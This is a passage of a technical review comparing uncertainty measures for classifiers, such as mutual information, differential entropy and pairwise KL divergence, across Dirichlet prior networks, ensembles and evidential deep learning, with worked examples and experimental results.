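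Ranking images by the larger C_c of the two serious grades worked best. Its miss rate, averaged over all possible shares of images kept, was 0.285, compared with 0.436 for mutual information and 0.604 for total uncertainty. Ranking by the sum of the serious grades' raw variances gave 0.650, so dividing by the mean made a large difference. When the network kept 80% of the images, it missed 30% of the serious cases with C_c and 34% with mutual information, a smaller gap.

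Part of this gain arises because the score takes into account which grades matter, and mutual information cannot. But another score that also does so, the sum of a two-class mutual information for each serious grade, reached only 0.452. The exact share was not among the ten scores compared, so the result doesn't show that the approximation is better than the quantity it approximates.

The contributions also separated two kinds of error that mutual information could not. The average mutual information was 0.024 when the network graded the most serious cases as healthy and 0.027 when it placed them one grade too low. In the first group, the second most serious grade contributed the most, while in the second group, the healthy grade's contribution was elevated.

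### Where the approximation fails

The next term of the expansion shows when to distrust C_c. Its size relative to C_c is

ρ_c = |E[(μ_c − m_c)³]| / (3 m_c Var(μ_c)),

which is large when a few predictions give a rare class far more probability than the others do. Toure and Stephens treat a value above 0.3 as a warning, though they stress that the threshold depends on the task. In the confident Dirichlet example, ρ_c is 0.64 for each class without observations. There C_c is 0.0048 and the exact share is 0.0041. Including the next term would give 0.0017, which is further off, so ρ_c is useful as a warning but not as a correction.

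On the retina images, ρ_c was below the threshold for more than 94% of the images in the safe grades, but for only 63% of those in the most serious grade. The approximation was therefore least reliable for the most important class. Over the whole test set, the sum of the contributions still ranked images almost exactly as mutual information did, with a rank correlation of 0.998.

The results depended on the source of the predictions. With Monte Carlo dropout, the score based on C_c worsened to 0.419, barely better than mutual information at 0.425. A variant that also required the probabilities of a safe and a serious grade to move in opposite directions between passes scored 0.197. This variant was also best for an ensemble of five networks, but for the Bayesian network it scored 0.416, much worse than the simpler C_c score. Choosing between them therefore requires validation data from the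 system that will be used.

The sum overestimates mutual information when there are many rare classes. On CIFAR-100, an image task with 100 classes, it exceeded mutual information by 17% for a Bayesian network and by 89% for dropout. In the extreme case where the members split evenly between ten classes, with each member certain of its answer, the sum is 4.5 while the mutual information is 2.30.

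This error may even help detect unfamiliar inputs. Toure and Stephens trained networks on pictures of clothing, tested them on Japanese characters, and measured AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. The sum reached 73.5% and mutual information 72.4%. They trace the advantage to the error term, which was larger for the unfamiliar images. But the gain is about as large as the variation between training runs, and it shrank to 0.1 points with a five-network ensemble on hospital records.

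In a third experiment, they replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels at random, which makes the data more ambiguous. When the whole network was Bayesian, both the sum and mutual information changed little compared with the average entropy. When only the last part was Bayesian, on top of a frozen pretrained network, both measures rose by 0.7% to 2% for each 1% rise in average entropy. The results depended far more on how the predictions were produced than on which measure was used.

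### Estimating mutual information from a few members

The mutual information of an ensemble of M members is at most ln M. Each member has weight 1/M in the mean, so no member's probability for a class can be more than M times the mean probability. Every logarithm in the KL divergence is therefore at most ln M, and so is their average. The limit is 0.69 for two members, 1.61 for five and 2.30 for ten, and the ensemble reaches it only when no two members assign probability to the same class.

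With many classes, this limit can hide most of the disagreement. If each model in a large population assigns probability 1 to a class picked at random from 1,000, the true mutual information is ln 1000, or 6.91, but an estimate from five of those models can be at most ln 5, or 1.61. Wimmer and colleagues note that the resources needed for training usually limit deep ensembles to between five and ten members, and warn that such a small sample will miss the less likely predictions.

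Small ensembles also underestimate mutual information on average. The average entropy of the members is unbiased, but the entropy of their mean tends to be too low because entropy is concave, so random errors in the mean lower it more than they raise it. For small spreads, the variance formula gives the size of the bias. The variance of M independent draws around their own mean is, on average, 1 − 1/M times the true variance, so the expected estimate is about 1 − 1/M times the true mutual information, or 80% for five members, 90% for ten and 97% for thirty.

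Multiplying by M/(M − 1) removes this bias when the spread is small, but it can't recover disagreement hidden by the ln M limit. The correction doesn't change the ranking of inputs if all of them use the same number of members, but it matters when comparing ensembles of different sizes or applying a threshold from one to another. Toure and Stephens include the correction by dividing by M − 1 in their variances, so with five members their sum is 25% higher than the ordinary estimate of mutual information, ignoring approximation error.

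Random error is a bigger problem than bias when ranking inputs. With two classes and normally distributed predictions that are close together, the standard deviation of the estimate is 71% of its expected value for five members, 47% for ten and 26% for thirty. A five-member ensemble can easily give estimates that differ by a factor of two for inputs with the same true disagreement. A single Dirichlet network doesn't have this sampling error, though its output may still be wrong.

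### Reverse and pairwise variants

Mutual information compares each prediction with the average prediction. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger et al., 2023) objects that this treats the average as the truth, although it may not match any model that the training data support. The paper argues that any of the sampled models could be the true one, so each should be compared with every other. Its measure is the expected pairwise KL divergence, the average of KL(μ ‖ μ′) where μ and μ′ are the predictions of two independently drawn models.

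Pairwise divergence is the sum of mutual information and reverse mutual information, which averages KL(m ‖ μ) instead of KL(μ ‖ m). For the opposed pair, the reverse mutual information is 0.511, so the pairwise divergence is 0.368 + 0.511 = 0.879. When the spread is small, the two terms are nearly equal, so the pairwise divergence is about twice the mutual information.

The variants differ most when one model gives a class a probability near zero and another gives it a high probability. If the opposed members' predictions become more extreme, at (0.999, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.999), mutual information rises to 0.685 and pairwise divergence to 3.45. Replacing 0.001 with 0.000001 adds only 0.008 to mutual information but doubles the pairwise value to 6.91. With probabilities of exactly zero and one, both the pairwise and reverse values are infinite. Schweighofer and colleagues regard this as correct,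 since the outcome would be infinitely surprising under the wrong model. In practice, the largest scores depend on network probabilities far too small to check, or on the minimum that the code sets for them.

For a Dirichlet, the pairwise divergence has a very simple form. Combining the averages of ln μ_c and μ_c ln μ_c, and using ψ(α_c + 1) − ψ(α_c) = 1/α_c, makes every digamma term cancel and leaves

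pairwise divergence = (K − 1)/α0.

| Example | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information | Pairwise divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.0083 | 0.0113 | 0.0196 |
| Ambiguous | 0.0097 | 0.0099 | 0.0196 |
| Flat | 0.265 | 0.401 | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 0.844 | 5.82 | 6.67 |

With a fixed number of classes, the pairwise divergence thus depends only on the Dirichlet's precision. It is the same for the confident and ambiguous examples because they have the same amount of evidence, whereas mutual information is slightly higher for the ambiguous one.

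For an ensemble, the pairwise value equals −Σ m_c L_c minus the average entropy, where L_c is the members' average of ln μ_c, so no loop over pairs is needed. This value includes each member's zero divergence from itself. Multiplying by M/(M − 1) excludes those zeros. If the members are independent draws, the resulting estimate is unbiased at any spread, which is an advantage over mutual information.

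Schweighofer and colleagues tested the pairwise measure on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, by using it to detect unfamiliar pictures and natural pictures that tend to fool classifiers. It had a higher AUROC than mutual information in seven of eight comparisons. The largest gain, from 69.4% to 81.3%, was for ensembles that varied only the last layer of the network. For ensembles of whole networks, its AUROC was 0.1 points higher than that of mutual information on the unfamiliar pictures and 1.0 point lower on the misleading ones. The pairwise measure therefore helped most when the ensemble members were too similar to be a good sample.

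A follow-up by the same group found no single best measure. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) arranges nine measures in a grid by which model makes the prediction and what is used to approximate the truth. Mutual information, its reverse and the pairwise divergence are three of the entries. When one fixed member of a deep ensemble made the predictions, the best score for finding errors was that member's average divergence from the other members. When the ensemble average made them, the best score was the sum of the pairwise divergence and the average entropy. For choosing which examples to label, the results favoured scores that closely tracked the original mutual information.

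## When the two measures disagree, and which one to believe

Differential entropy and mutual information put the confident, ambiguous and flat examples in the same order. They disagree about the sparse example, which has the lowest differential entropy of the four and the highest mutual information. In the table, rank 1 means most certain.

| Example | Parameters | Differential entropy | Rank | Mutual information | Rank |
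|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | (100, 1, 1) | −7.25 | 2 | 0.0083 | 1 |
| Ambiguous | (34, 34, 34) | −3.45 | 3 | 0.0097 | 2 |
| Flat | (1, 1, 1) | −0.69 | 4 | 0.265 | 3 |
| Sparse | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | −13.02 | 1 | 0.844 | 4 |

Dirichlets with three equal parameters all have the same mean, so they show the effect of shape alone.

| Value of each parameter | Differential entropy | Mutual information |
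|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −13.02 | 0.844 |
| 0.5 | −1.16 | 0.432 |
| 1 | −0.69 | 0.265 |
| 3 | −1.22 | 0.103 |
| 10 | −2.27 | 0.033 |
| 34 | −3.45 | 0.0097 |

Differential entropy peaks when the parameters equal 1 and falls on both sides, while mutual information keeps rising as the parameters shrink, towards a limit of ln 3, or 1.099. When the parameters are close to zero, almost every draw lands near a corner of the simplex. These regions take up almost no area, so differential entropy tends to minus infinity. The corners are also the points farthest from the average prediction, so the disagreement between draws, which mutual information measures, approaches its maximum.

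Two distributions with very different shapes can therefore have the same differential entropy. The rows for 0.5 and 3 have nearly the same differential entropy, but their mutual information differs by a factor of four.

The two measures can still disagree, though less dramatically, on the outputs of evidential networks, whose parameters are never below 1. Differential entropy ranks (14, 1, 1) as slightly more certain than (34, 34, 34), even though its precision is much smaller. Mutual information ranks (14, 1, 1) as much less certain, with a value of 0.053 compared with 0.0097, so in this case it follows the amount of evidence.

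### The noisy-digit test

An experiment by Malinin and Gales shows how much the choice of measure can matter. They trained a prior network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested whether its uncertainty could be used to detect 15,000 handwritten characters from OMNIGLOT, which covers many alphabets. Every measure worked almost perfectly on clean images. They then made the digits ambiguous by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the inputs during both training and testing.

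| Network | Measure | AUROC without noise | AUROC with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Total uncertainty | 98.8% | 58.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Total uncertainty | 98.8% | 58.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Mutual information | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| Prior network | Total uncertainty | 100.0% | 51.8% |
| Prior network | Mutual information | 99.5% | 22.3% |
| Prior network | Differential entropy | 100.0% | 99.8% |

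An AUROC of 22.3% is well below chance, so the score separated the two groups in the wrong direction. In about 78% of pairs, the familiar digit had higher mutual information than the unfamiliar character. The formula alone can't explain this, because the same formula reached an AUROC of 79.1% with dropout.

The prior network's three results could all be explained if it gave sparse Dirichlets to the noisy digits and nearly flat ones to the OMNIGLOT characters. Both shapes have a roughly uniform mean, so total uncertainty would separate the two datasets only about as well as chance. The sparse shape has higher mutual information, so that measure would wrongly rank the digits as more uncertain than the characters. Differential entropy would rank them correctly because it is far lower for the sparse shape.

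This explanation is an inference, but the training method makes it plausible.

### What forward and reverse KL training do where classes overlap

With three classes, a prior network's target for a training example of class 1 is typically a Dirichlet with parameters (101, 1, 1). The 2018 networks learned by minimising the forward KL divergence, KL(target ‖ output). *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) explains why this loss goes wrong where classes overlap and proposes minimising KL(output ‖ target) instead.

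Suppose inputs in some region carry each of the three labels equally often. The network can't distinguish these inputs, so it must give one output that fits all three targets on average.

Under the forward divergence, the average target is a mixture with a peak in every corner. The divergence heavily penalises an output with almost no mass where the target has some, so the output has to cover all three corners. A single Dirichlet can do this only by pushing its mass outwards. The best fit is the Dirichlet whose average of ln μ_c matches the average over the targets. Within each target, the average of ln μ_c is −0.020 for the labelled class and −5.207 for each of the others, which gives −3.478 when averaged over the three equally common labels. Solving ψ(a) − ψ(3a) = −3.478 gives a ≈ 0.22, so the network should output about (0.22, 0.22, 0.22), a sparse Dirichlet.

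Under the reverse divergence, averaging the loss is the same as averaging the parameters of the targets. Each parameter becomes (101 + 1 + 1)/3, or 34.3. The resulting distribution is almost exactly the one in the ambiguous example, which has the shape the network is supposed to produce.

| Input | Training | Best output | Differential entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full class overlap | Forward KL | (0.22, 0.22, 0.22) | −4.2 | 0.66 |
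| Full class overlap | Reverse KL | (34.3, 34.3, 34.3) | −3.5 | 0.0096 |
| Unfamiliar | Either | (1, 1, 1) | −0.69 | 0.265 |

With forward training, mutual information is higher for the overlap than for the unfamiliar input, the same reversal seen in the noisy-digit test. Differential entropy ranks the two correctly with either kind of training because it is low for both the sparse shape and the central peak. For the same reason, it can't be used to detect that the network has learned the wrong shape.

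Malinin and Gales confirmed the reversal in 2019 on the three overlapping Gaussian clouds from their earlier work. After forward training, mutual information was higher along the decision boundaries than outside the training data. After reverse training, it was low throughout the training data and high outside it. The low differential entropy they found for overlapping clouds in 2018 is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, because a sparse Dirichlet would also have produced it.

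The 2019 paper does not discuss the noisy digits, and the 2018 networks used smoothed targets, so the parameters calculated here need not match theirs. Looking at the network's outputs would settle whether the explanation is right. If it is, the outputs for many noisy digits should include parameters below 1.

Training with the forward divergence can also reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the error rate was 14.7% with the forward divergence, 7.5% with the reverse, and 8.0% for a standard network. None of these networks used an additional loss to improve classification. The problem arises when each input has only one label. The forward divergence is still a sensible choice when the correct second-order distribution for each input, or samples from it, are available, as when distilling an ensemble.

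### Training sparse outputs on purpose

A sparse Dirichlet can also be the intended signal for an unfamiliar input. Nandy, Hsu and Lee, in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (2020), argue that even training with the reverse KL divergence leaves the outputs for ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs too similar. This training divides the target's evidence among the overlapping classes, which flattens the output. A misclassified familiar image might get Dirichlet parameters of (10, 10, 10) and an unfamiliar one (3, 3, 3), with mutual information of 0.03 and 0.10. Changing the second output to (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) raises its mutual information to 0.84.

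Their loss controls the mean and the size of the parameters separately. Cross-entropy moves the mean towards the correct class for familiar inputs and towards equal probabilities for unfamiliar ones. A second term passes each raw score through a sigmoid function, which maps it to a number between 0 and 1, and averages the results over the classes. Training raises this average for familiar inputs and lowers it for unfamiliar ones. Each α_c is the exponential of a raw score, so scores of 5 and −5 give parameters of about 148 and 0.007. Rewarding the precision directly would not work as well, because the precision has no upper limit and could outweigh the cross-entropy.

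Nandy and colleagues trained one version of the network to give flatter Dirichlets to unfamiliar images and another to give sparse ones. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar test images from TinyImageNet. The first version had an AUROC of 98.0% with either measure. The second reached 99.0% with mutual information but only 6.0% with differential entropy.

Reversing the sign of differential entropy would turn the 6.0% into 94.0%, but this isn't a reliable fix. When the familiar images came from CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 94.5% for mutual information but 38.1% for differential entropy, or 61.9% after reversal. Confident predictions on familiar images are also very sharp, so a low differential entropy can come from either a familiar or an unfamiliar image.

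The probability of the most likely class can separate them, since it is high for a confident prediction and low for a symmetric sparse one. Nandy and colleagues therefore combined it with differential entropy and measured how far apart misclassified and unfamiliar images lay on the two scores together. With CIFAR-100, the KL divergence between the two groups was 44.5 for the sparse version and 1.8 for the flatter one. With CIFAR-10, the gain was small, from 1.5 to 2.1. (One sentence in their paper states that differential entropy is highest for sharp Dirichlets. This is the wrong way round, although their numerical examples are correct.)

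Mutual information failed in the noisy-digit test, probably because the sparse outputs belonged to familiar inputs. In this experiment, the sparse outputs belonged to unfamiliar inputs, so differential entropy failed. Neither measure can show whether a sparse output comes from a familiar or an unfamiliar input, because that depends on the model's training.

### Conflict or ignorance

Wimmer and colleagues object to mutual information on more general grounds. Their examples have two classes, so a second-order distribution is a belief about a coin's bias. They measure uncertainty in bits.

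If the learner considers every bias equally likely, the mutual information is 0.28 bits. Total uncertainty is 1 bit, so the remaining 0.72 bits count as aleatoric, even though the learner has never seen the coin flipped. If the learner instead knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, the mutual information is 1 bit, the highest possible value, even though this learner has ruled out every other bias. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than it measures ignorance.

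Mutual information can be low even when models have learned little, because they can still make similar predictions. In one of their experiments, they trained classifiers on only 1% of the MNIST training images and scaled uncertainty to run from 0 to 1. The average mutual information was just 0.017 for an ensemble of ten networks, but 0.77 for a Laplace approximation, which builds a distribution over the weights around one trained network.

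Mutual information can be defended as a measure of how much a learner would gain from the next label. The second learner learns everything about the coin from one flip, a gain of exactly 1 bit. The first learner gains only 0.28 bits from one flip, but later flips continue to be informative. Six flips give the first learner 0.95 bits in total and seven give 1.03, more than the second learner can ever gain. Mutual information is therefore the right measure of the value of one label, but not of how much remains to be learned. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that it was originally used in active learning for a purpose other than measuring uncertainty about a prediction.

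*Subjective Risk Decomposition* replies that the choice of measure follows from the loss used to score predictions. Mutual information is the disagreement that results from the logarithmic loss, which penalises a prediction by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true class. Predictions at opposite corners are as far from their average as possible under this loss, so they should have the largest disagreement. On this view, the mathematics of mutual information is sound, and the objection is to the choice of loss.

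It is also debatable whether a uniform belief represents ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues themselves cite the argument that such a belief can't distinguish a learner who knows nothing from one who knows that all the possibilities are equally likely. This is a problem for differential entropy too, since it is highest for the flat Dirichlet.

### Testing both measures on the same axioms

Wimmer and colleagues list properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have. They check mutual information against these properties, and differential entropy can be checked the same way. One of the properties involves a mean-preserving spread, which replaces each possible prediction with a random one whose average is the original prediction.

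| Requirement | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Never negative (A0) | Yes | No |
| Zero for a belief concentrated on one prediction (A1) | Yes | No, it tends to minus infinity |
| Highest for the uniform belief (A2) | No | Yes |
| Rises under a mean-preserving spread (A3) | Yes | No |
| Unchanged if the belief shifts without changing shape (A5) | No | Yes |

(A4 concerns only aleatoric and total uncertainty.)

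Taking the exponential of differential entropy repairs its failures on A0 and A1. The result is never negative, tends to zero as the belief concentrates on one prediction, and ranks inputs in the same order as differential entropy. The failure on A3 is more serious, because spreading the flat Dirichlet out towards the corners of the simplex lowers differential entropy.

For A5, Wimmer and colleagues compare a uniform belief on biases from 0.3 to 0.7 with one on biases from 0.45 to 0.85. They give the mutual information as 0.04 and 0.08 bits. The first value is 0.039 before rounding and the second should be 0.043, so the violation is real but much smaller than it appears. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* gives the correct values in nats, 0.027 and 0.030. It also proves that, among the measures it derives from loss functions, only those based on a squared loss satisfy A5 in general. The differential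 entropy is the same for both beliefs, ln 0.4, or −0.92 nats.

The entry for mutual information under A3 contradicts Proposition 4 of Wimmer and colleagues, which states that it violates this axiom. The proposition is wrong, and the proof takes three steps:

1. Mutual information is H(m) − E[H(μ)]. A mean-preserving spread leaves m unchanged, so it leaves H(m) unchanged.
2. Shannon entropy is concave. By Jensen's inequality, replacing a prediction μ with random predictions that average to μ can't raise the average entropy.
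3. E[H(μ)] therefore stays the same or falls, and mutual information stays the same or rises. Entropy is strictly concave, so any real spread makes it rise.

The example for the proposition moves from two equally likely biases, 0.45 and 0.95, to the uniform belief. This isn't a mean-preserving spread, because the mean changes from 0.7 to 0.5. Mutual information rises from 0.24 to 0.28 bits, so it would not have violated the axiom anyway.

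The correction exposes a conflict between the axioms. Suppose we start with the uniform belief about the coin's bias and replace each bias θ with a two-headed coin with probability θ and a two-tailed coin otherwise. The average for each θ is still θ, so this is a mean-preserving spread, and the resulting belief gives probability 1/2 to each of the two coins. The strict version of A3 requires this belief to be more uncertain than the uniform one, but A2 requires the uniform belief to have maximum uncertainty, so no measure can satisfy both. Under the weaker version of A3, which only forbids a fall in uncertainty, the two beliefs would have to be equally uncertain.

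Choosing between differential entropy and mutual information therefore means choosing between A2 and A3. Differential entropy is highest when the distribution over class probabilities is uniform, while mutual information is highest when that distribution is split evenly among the corners, where one class has all the probability.

### Reading the two numbers together

The flat Dirichlet gives a reference value for each measure. With three classes, these are −0.69 for differential entropy and 0.265 for mutual information.

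| Differential entropy | Mutual information | Likely shape | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the flat value | Far below the flat value | One sharp peak | The model has settled on a prediction. Total uncertainty shows whether it favours one class or a mixture. |
| Near the flat value | Near the flat value | Spread over the simplex | The model has little evidence. |
| Far below the flat value | Above the flat value | Mass at several corners or edges | The model expects a clear-cut answer but hasn't settled on one. The meaning depends on its training. |

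When differential entropy is near its maximum, the density is almost flat, so mutual information can't be very low. Mutual information above its value for a flat density is a useful warning that at least one parameter is below 1, because no Dirichlet with every parameter at 1 or more can exceed that value.

In the third case, mutual information is the measure to believe if the network was deliberately trained to give sparse outputs for unfamiliar inputs. Differential entropy is the one to believe if the network learned from single labels with the forward divergence and flat Dirichlets were the target for unfamiliar inputs. If the training method is unknown, running the network on familiar but ambiguous inputs and on unfamiliar ones will show which group has parameters below 1.

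When every parameter is at least 1, the third case can't arise. If the measures still disagree about two inputs, compare their precisions.

An ensemble has no differential entropy, but the average entropy of its members can help distinguish the second case from the third. If mutual information is high and the average entropy is low, the members are individually confident but disagree with one another. If both are high, many members are unsure.

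## How both measures change with the number of classes

The flat Dirichlet's reference values depend on the number of classes. With three classes, its differential entropy is −0.69 and its mutual information is 0.265. With 1,000 classes, they are −5,905 and 0.422.

The differential entropy of the flat Dirichlet is −ln Γ(K), or −ln (K − 1)!. Its mutual information is g(1) − g(K), where g(a) = ψ(a + 1) − ln a as before. For a whole number K, ψ(K + 1) equals H_K − γ. Here H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K is the harmonic number, and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.5772. Substituting gives

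mutual information = ln K − H_K + 1.

| Classes K | Differential entropy | Total uncertainty | Average entropy of a draw | Standard deviation of that entropy | Mutual information | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 28% |
| 3 | −0.69 | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.197 | 0.265 | 24% |
| 10 | −12.8 | 2.303 | 1.929 | 0.149 | 0.374 | 16% |
| 100 | −359 | 4.605 | 4.187 | 0.053 | 0.418 | 9% |
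| 1,000 | −5,905 | 6.908 | 6.485 | 0.017 | 0.422 | 6% |

Differential entropy falls as the number of classes K grows because the simplex of class probabilities shrinks. The simplex has volume 1/(K − 1)! when measured in the first K − 1 probabilities, and the differential entropy of the flat Dirichlet is the logarithm of that volume. For K = 1,000 it is −5,905, which reflects the size of the simplex rather than how certain the model is.

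### Why mutual information levels off

As K grows, H_K − ln K approaches Euler's constant γ, so the mutual information of the flat Dirichlet approaches 1 − γ, or about 0.4228. The difference from this limit is about 1/(2K), so with 100 classes the value is within 0.005 of it.

Under a flat Dirichlet, mutual information approaches a limit as the number of classes, K, grows. One can sample from this distribution by drawing K independent exponential random variables with mean 1 and dividing each by their sum. When K is large, the sum is close to K, so the ratio of each class's probability μ_c to its mean m_c = 1/K is close to a single exponential variable, X. Mutual information is the sum over classes of the average of μ_c ln(μ_c/m_c). Each of these K terms is close to 1/K times the average of X ln X, which is 1 − γ, so their sum approaches 1 − γ.

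For a uniform belief, total uncertainty grows with the number of classes K as ln K, and mutual information makes up a shrinking share of it. Because ln K is also the largest possible mutual information, Wimmer and colleagues' objection to how mutual information treats a uniform belief becomes stronger with more classes. The uniform belief's mutual information is 28% of the maximum with two classes and 6% with 1,000.

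### Why a flat Dirichlet stops producing varied predictions

With three classes, vectors drawn from the flat Dirichlet include confident predictions, even splits and everything in between. With 1,000 classes they nearly all have the same entropy. Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek (2001), in *Entropy and Inference, Revisited*, found this while studying how to estimate the entropy of a distribution over many categories, such as words, from too few samples. They considered Dirichlet priors with the same parameter β for every category. The entropy of a vector drawn from such a prior has

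mean = ψ(α0 + 1) − ψ(β + 1),

variance = (β + 1)/(α0 + 1) × ψ′(β + 1) − ψ′(α0 + 1),

where α0 = Kβ and ψ′ is the slope of ψ. For the flat Dirichlet on 1,000 classes, the mean is 6.485 and the standard deviation is 0.017.

(These formulas are in nats, as in Nemenman (2002), *Inference of Entropies of Discrete Random Variables with Unknown Cardinalities*. The 2001 version uses bits but divides the variance by ln 2 only once, where the conversion needs two divisions. Code copied from it gives standard deviations that are 17% too small.)

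With 1,000 classes, a typical draw is as uncertain as an even choice among about 655 classes. The largest class probability averages H_K/K, or 0.0075, and only about 4% of draws give any class a probability above 0.01. The chance that some class exceeds 0.9 is K × 0.1^(K − 1), which is 3% for three classes and about 10^−996 for 1,000.

With many classes, a flat Dirichlet makes it nearly certain that no class has a high probability. Its density is uniform over the simplex, but almost all of a high-dimensional simplex consists of probability vectors that are moderately uneven to a similar degree. The draws differ in which classes have slightly higher probabilities, and mutual information measures only that difference.

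This also undermines the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues point out that without any knowledge, the true aleatoric uncertainty could be anywhere between zero and its maximum. But a network that outputs the flat Dirichlet on 1,000 classes gives an average entropy of 6.49, and the entropy under that distribution is almost always close to this average. An unfamiliar but clear photograph would get the same estimate as a hopelessly blurred one.

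Nemenman and colleagues drew a distribution over 1,000 categories from the prior with β = 0.02, then estimated its entropy from samples, assuming β to be 0.001, 0.02 or 1. The two wrong values of β gave wrong estimates with narrow error bars. In their analysis, the prior dominates the estimate until the samples cover the categories well.

Entropy varies most between draws when the precision is near 1, or equivalently when β is about 1/K. For large K, the draws then have an average entropy of about 1 nat and a standard deviation of 0.42. This spread is still narrow compared with the range from 0 to 6.9 nats, and most of the draws concentrate on a few classes.

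### Three ways mutual information can grow

The levelling off depends on giving each class a parameter of 1, which makes the precision grow with K. The table shows the mutual information of Dirichlets with equal parameters.

| Held fixed as K grows | K = 2 | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each parameter at 1 | 0.193 | 0.374 | 0.418 | 0.422 | Approaches a constant |
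| Precision at 1 | 0.307 | 1.456 | 3.62 | 5.91 | As ln K |
| Precision at 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00045 | 0.0049 | 0.049 | As K − 1 |

In the second row, each parameter is 1/K. The average entropy of a draw stays close to 1 nat while total uncertainty grows as ln K, so mutual information is close to ln K − 1.

The third row follows from the approximation g(a) ≈ 1/(2a) for large a. In the formula Σ m_c g(α_c) − g(α0), each class contributes (α_c/α0) × 1/(2α_c) = 1/(2α0), whatever its probability. The K classes add up to K/(2α0), and subtracting g(α0) leaves

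mutual information ≈ (K − 1)/(2α0).

A fixed amount of evidence thus leaves more disagreement when it has to cover more classes.

### Mutual information and vacuity

Many evidential networks output a simpler score called vacuity, or uncertainty mass, which in the standard design equals K/α0. Vacuity is 1 when there is no evidence and falls towards zero as evidence accumulates. When every parameter is large, mutual information is about (K − 1)/K times half the vacuity.

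*Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) derives the same approximation and compares the two scores on networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Both scores fell steadily as the precision rose, and both increased as the CIFAR-10 images were corrupted more severely with snow, brightness changes, pixelation or noise. The epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble followed a different pattern.

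Vacuity and mutual information agree largely because, for a fixed number of classes, vacuity depends only on the total evidence and mutual information depends almost entirely on it. Their agreement confirms that the scores can replace each other, but not that either one measures what the network doesn't know. The choice between them made little practical difference in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024), where their AUPRs differed by at most 0.05 percentage points on six tests of detecting unfamiliar images with a CIFAR-10 network.

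The approximation needs every parameter to be large. The proof in Liu and colleagues uses this condition, but the proposition does not state it. Evidential training often leaves the wrong classes with almost no evidence, so their parameters stay near 1 however much evidence the correct class gets. Each of those classes contributes (1 − γ)/α0 instead of 1/(2α0), which makes the approximation about 18% too high. For example, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 units of evidence, all for one class, the mutual information is 0.211, but the approximation gives 0.250. The ranking of inputs hardly changes, but a threshold converted from one score to the other would be wrong.

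### How much weight to give the prior

The "plus 1" that an evidential network adds to each class's evidence is a prior. Its sum over the K classes is the prior weight, W, and the precision is the total evidence plus W. Setting W = K makes the Dirichlet flat when there is no evidence, but it also makes the same evidence count for less when there are more classes. *Noninformative Prior Weights for Dirichlet PDFs* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2022) gives an example with 100 classes. After 100 observations of one class and none of any other, the predicted probability of that class is only 101/200, or about one half.

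With W = K, a class needs 9K − 10 units of evidence to reach a probability of 0.9, which is 17 units for three classes and 8,990 for 1,000. With W = 2, about 18 units are enough for any large number of classes. De Campos and Benavoli (2011), in *Inference with Multinomial Data*, also found support for a weaker prior. They compared the mean squared error of estimates based on equal-parameter Dirichlet priors with that of plain observed frequencies. As the number of categories grew, the region where the Dirichlet estimates did better shrank quickly.

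The choice of W changes what "no evidence" looks like to both measures. These are the values for 1,000 classes:

| Prior weight W | Each parameter | Average entropy of a draw | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 6.49 | 0.42 | −5,905 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 5.03 | 1.87 | about −11,600 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 1.50 | 5.41 | about −494,000 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 5.91 | about −992,000 |

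All four rows describe a network that has found no evidence for any class, yet mutual information varies by a factor of 14. Each reduction in W makes this empty output look less certain by mutual information and more certain by differential entropy. A mutual information of 0.42 could therefore mean complete ignorance in one network and substantial evidence in another. Vacuity avoids this problem if it is defined as W/α0, which is always 1 when there is no evidence. Defining it as K/α0 gives 1,000 in the last row.

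*Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* proposes Re-EDL, which makes the prior weight tunable by replacing the 1 in each parameter with a constant λ, so that W = λK. When λ is zero, the prediction depends only on the proportions of the evidence, and as λ grows, the amount of evidence matters more. Tuning on validation data gave a λ of 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST. Both tasks have ten classes, but with no evidence the mutual information is 0.45 for the CIFAR-10 network and 1.46 for the MNIST network, compared with 0.37 for the usual λ of 1.

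Re-EDL also drops two terms from the usual training loss, one that shrinks the variance of the Dirichlet and one that applies a KL penalty to evidence for the wrong classes. The table shows the AUPR, averaged over the six test sets, for detecting unfamiliar images when CIFAR-10 is the familiar data.

| Version | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| Standard evidential network | 82.32% |
| Tuned λ only | 83.75% |
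| Both loss terms removed, λ = 1 | 85.12% |
| Full Re-EDL | 85.46% |

Tuning λ improves the standard network by 1.43 points, but by only 0.34 points after the two loss terms are removed. The 0.34-point gain is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which is 1.41 points for full Re-EDL. Most of the improvement comes from removing the KL penalty, and putting it back lowers the full method's score by 1.73 points.

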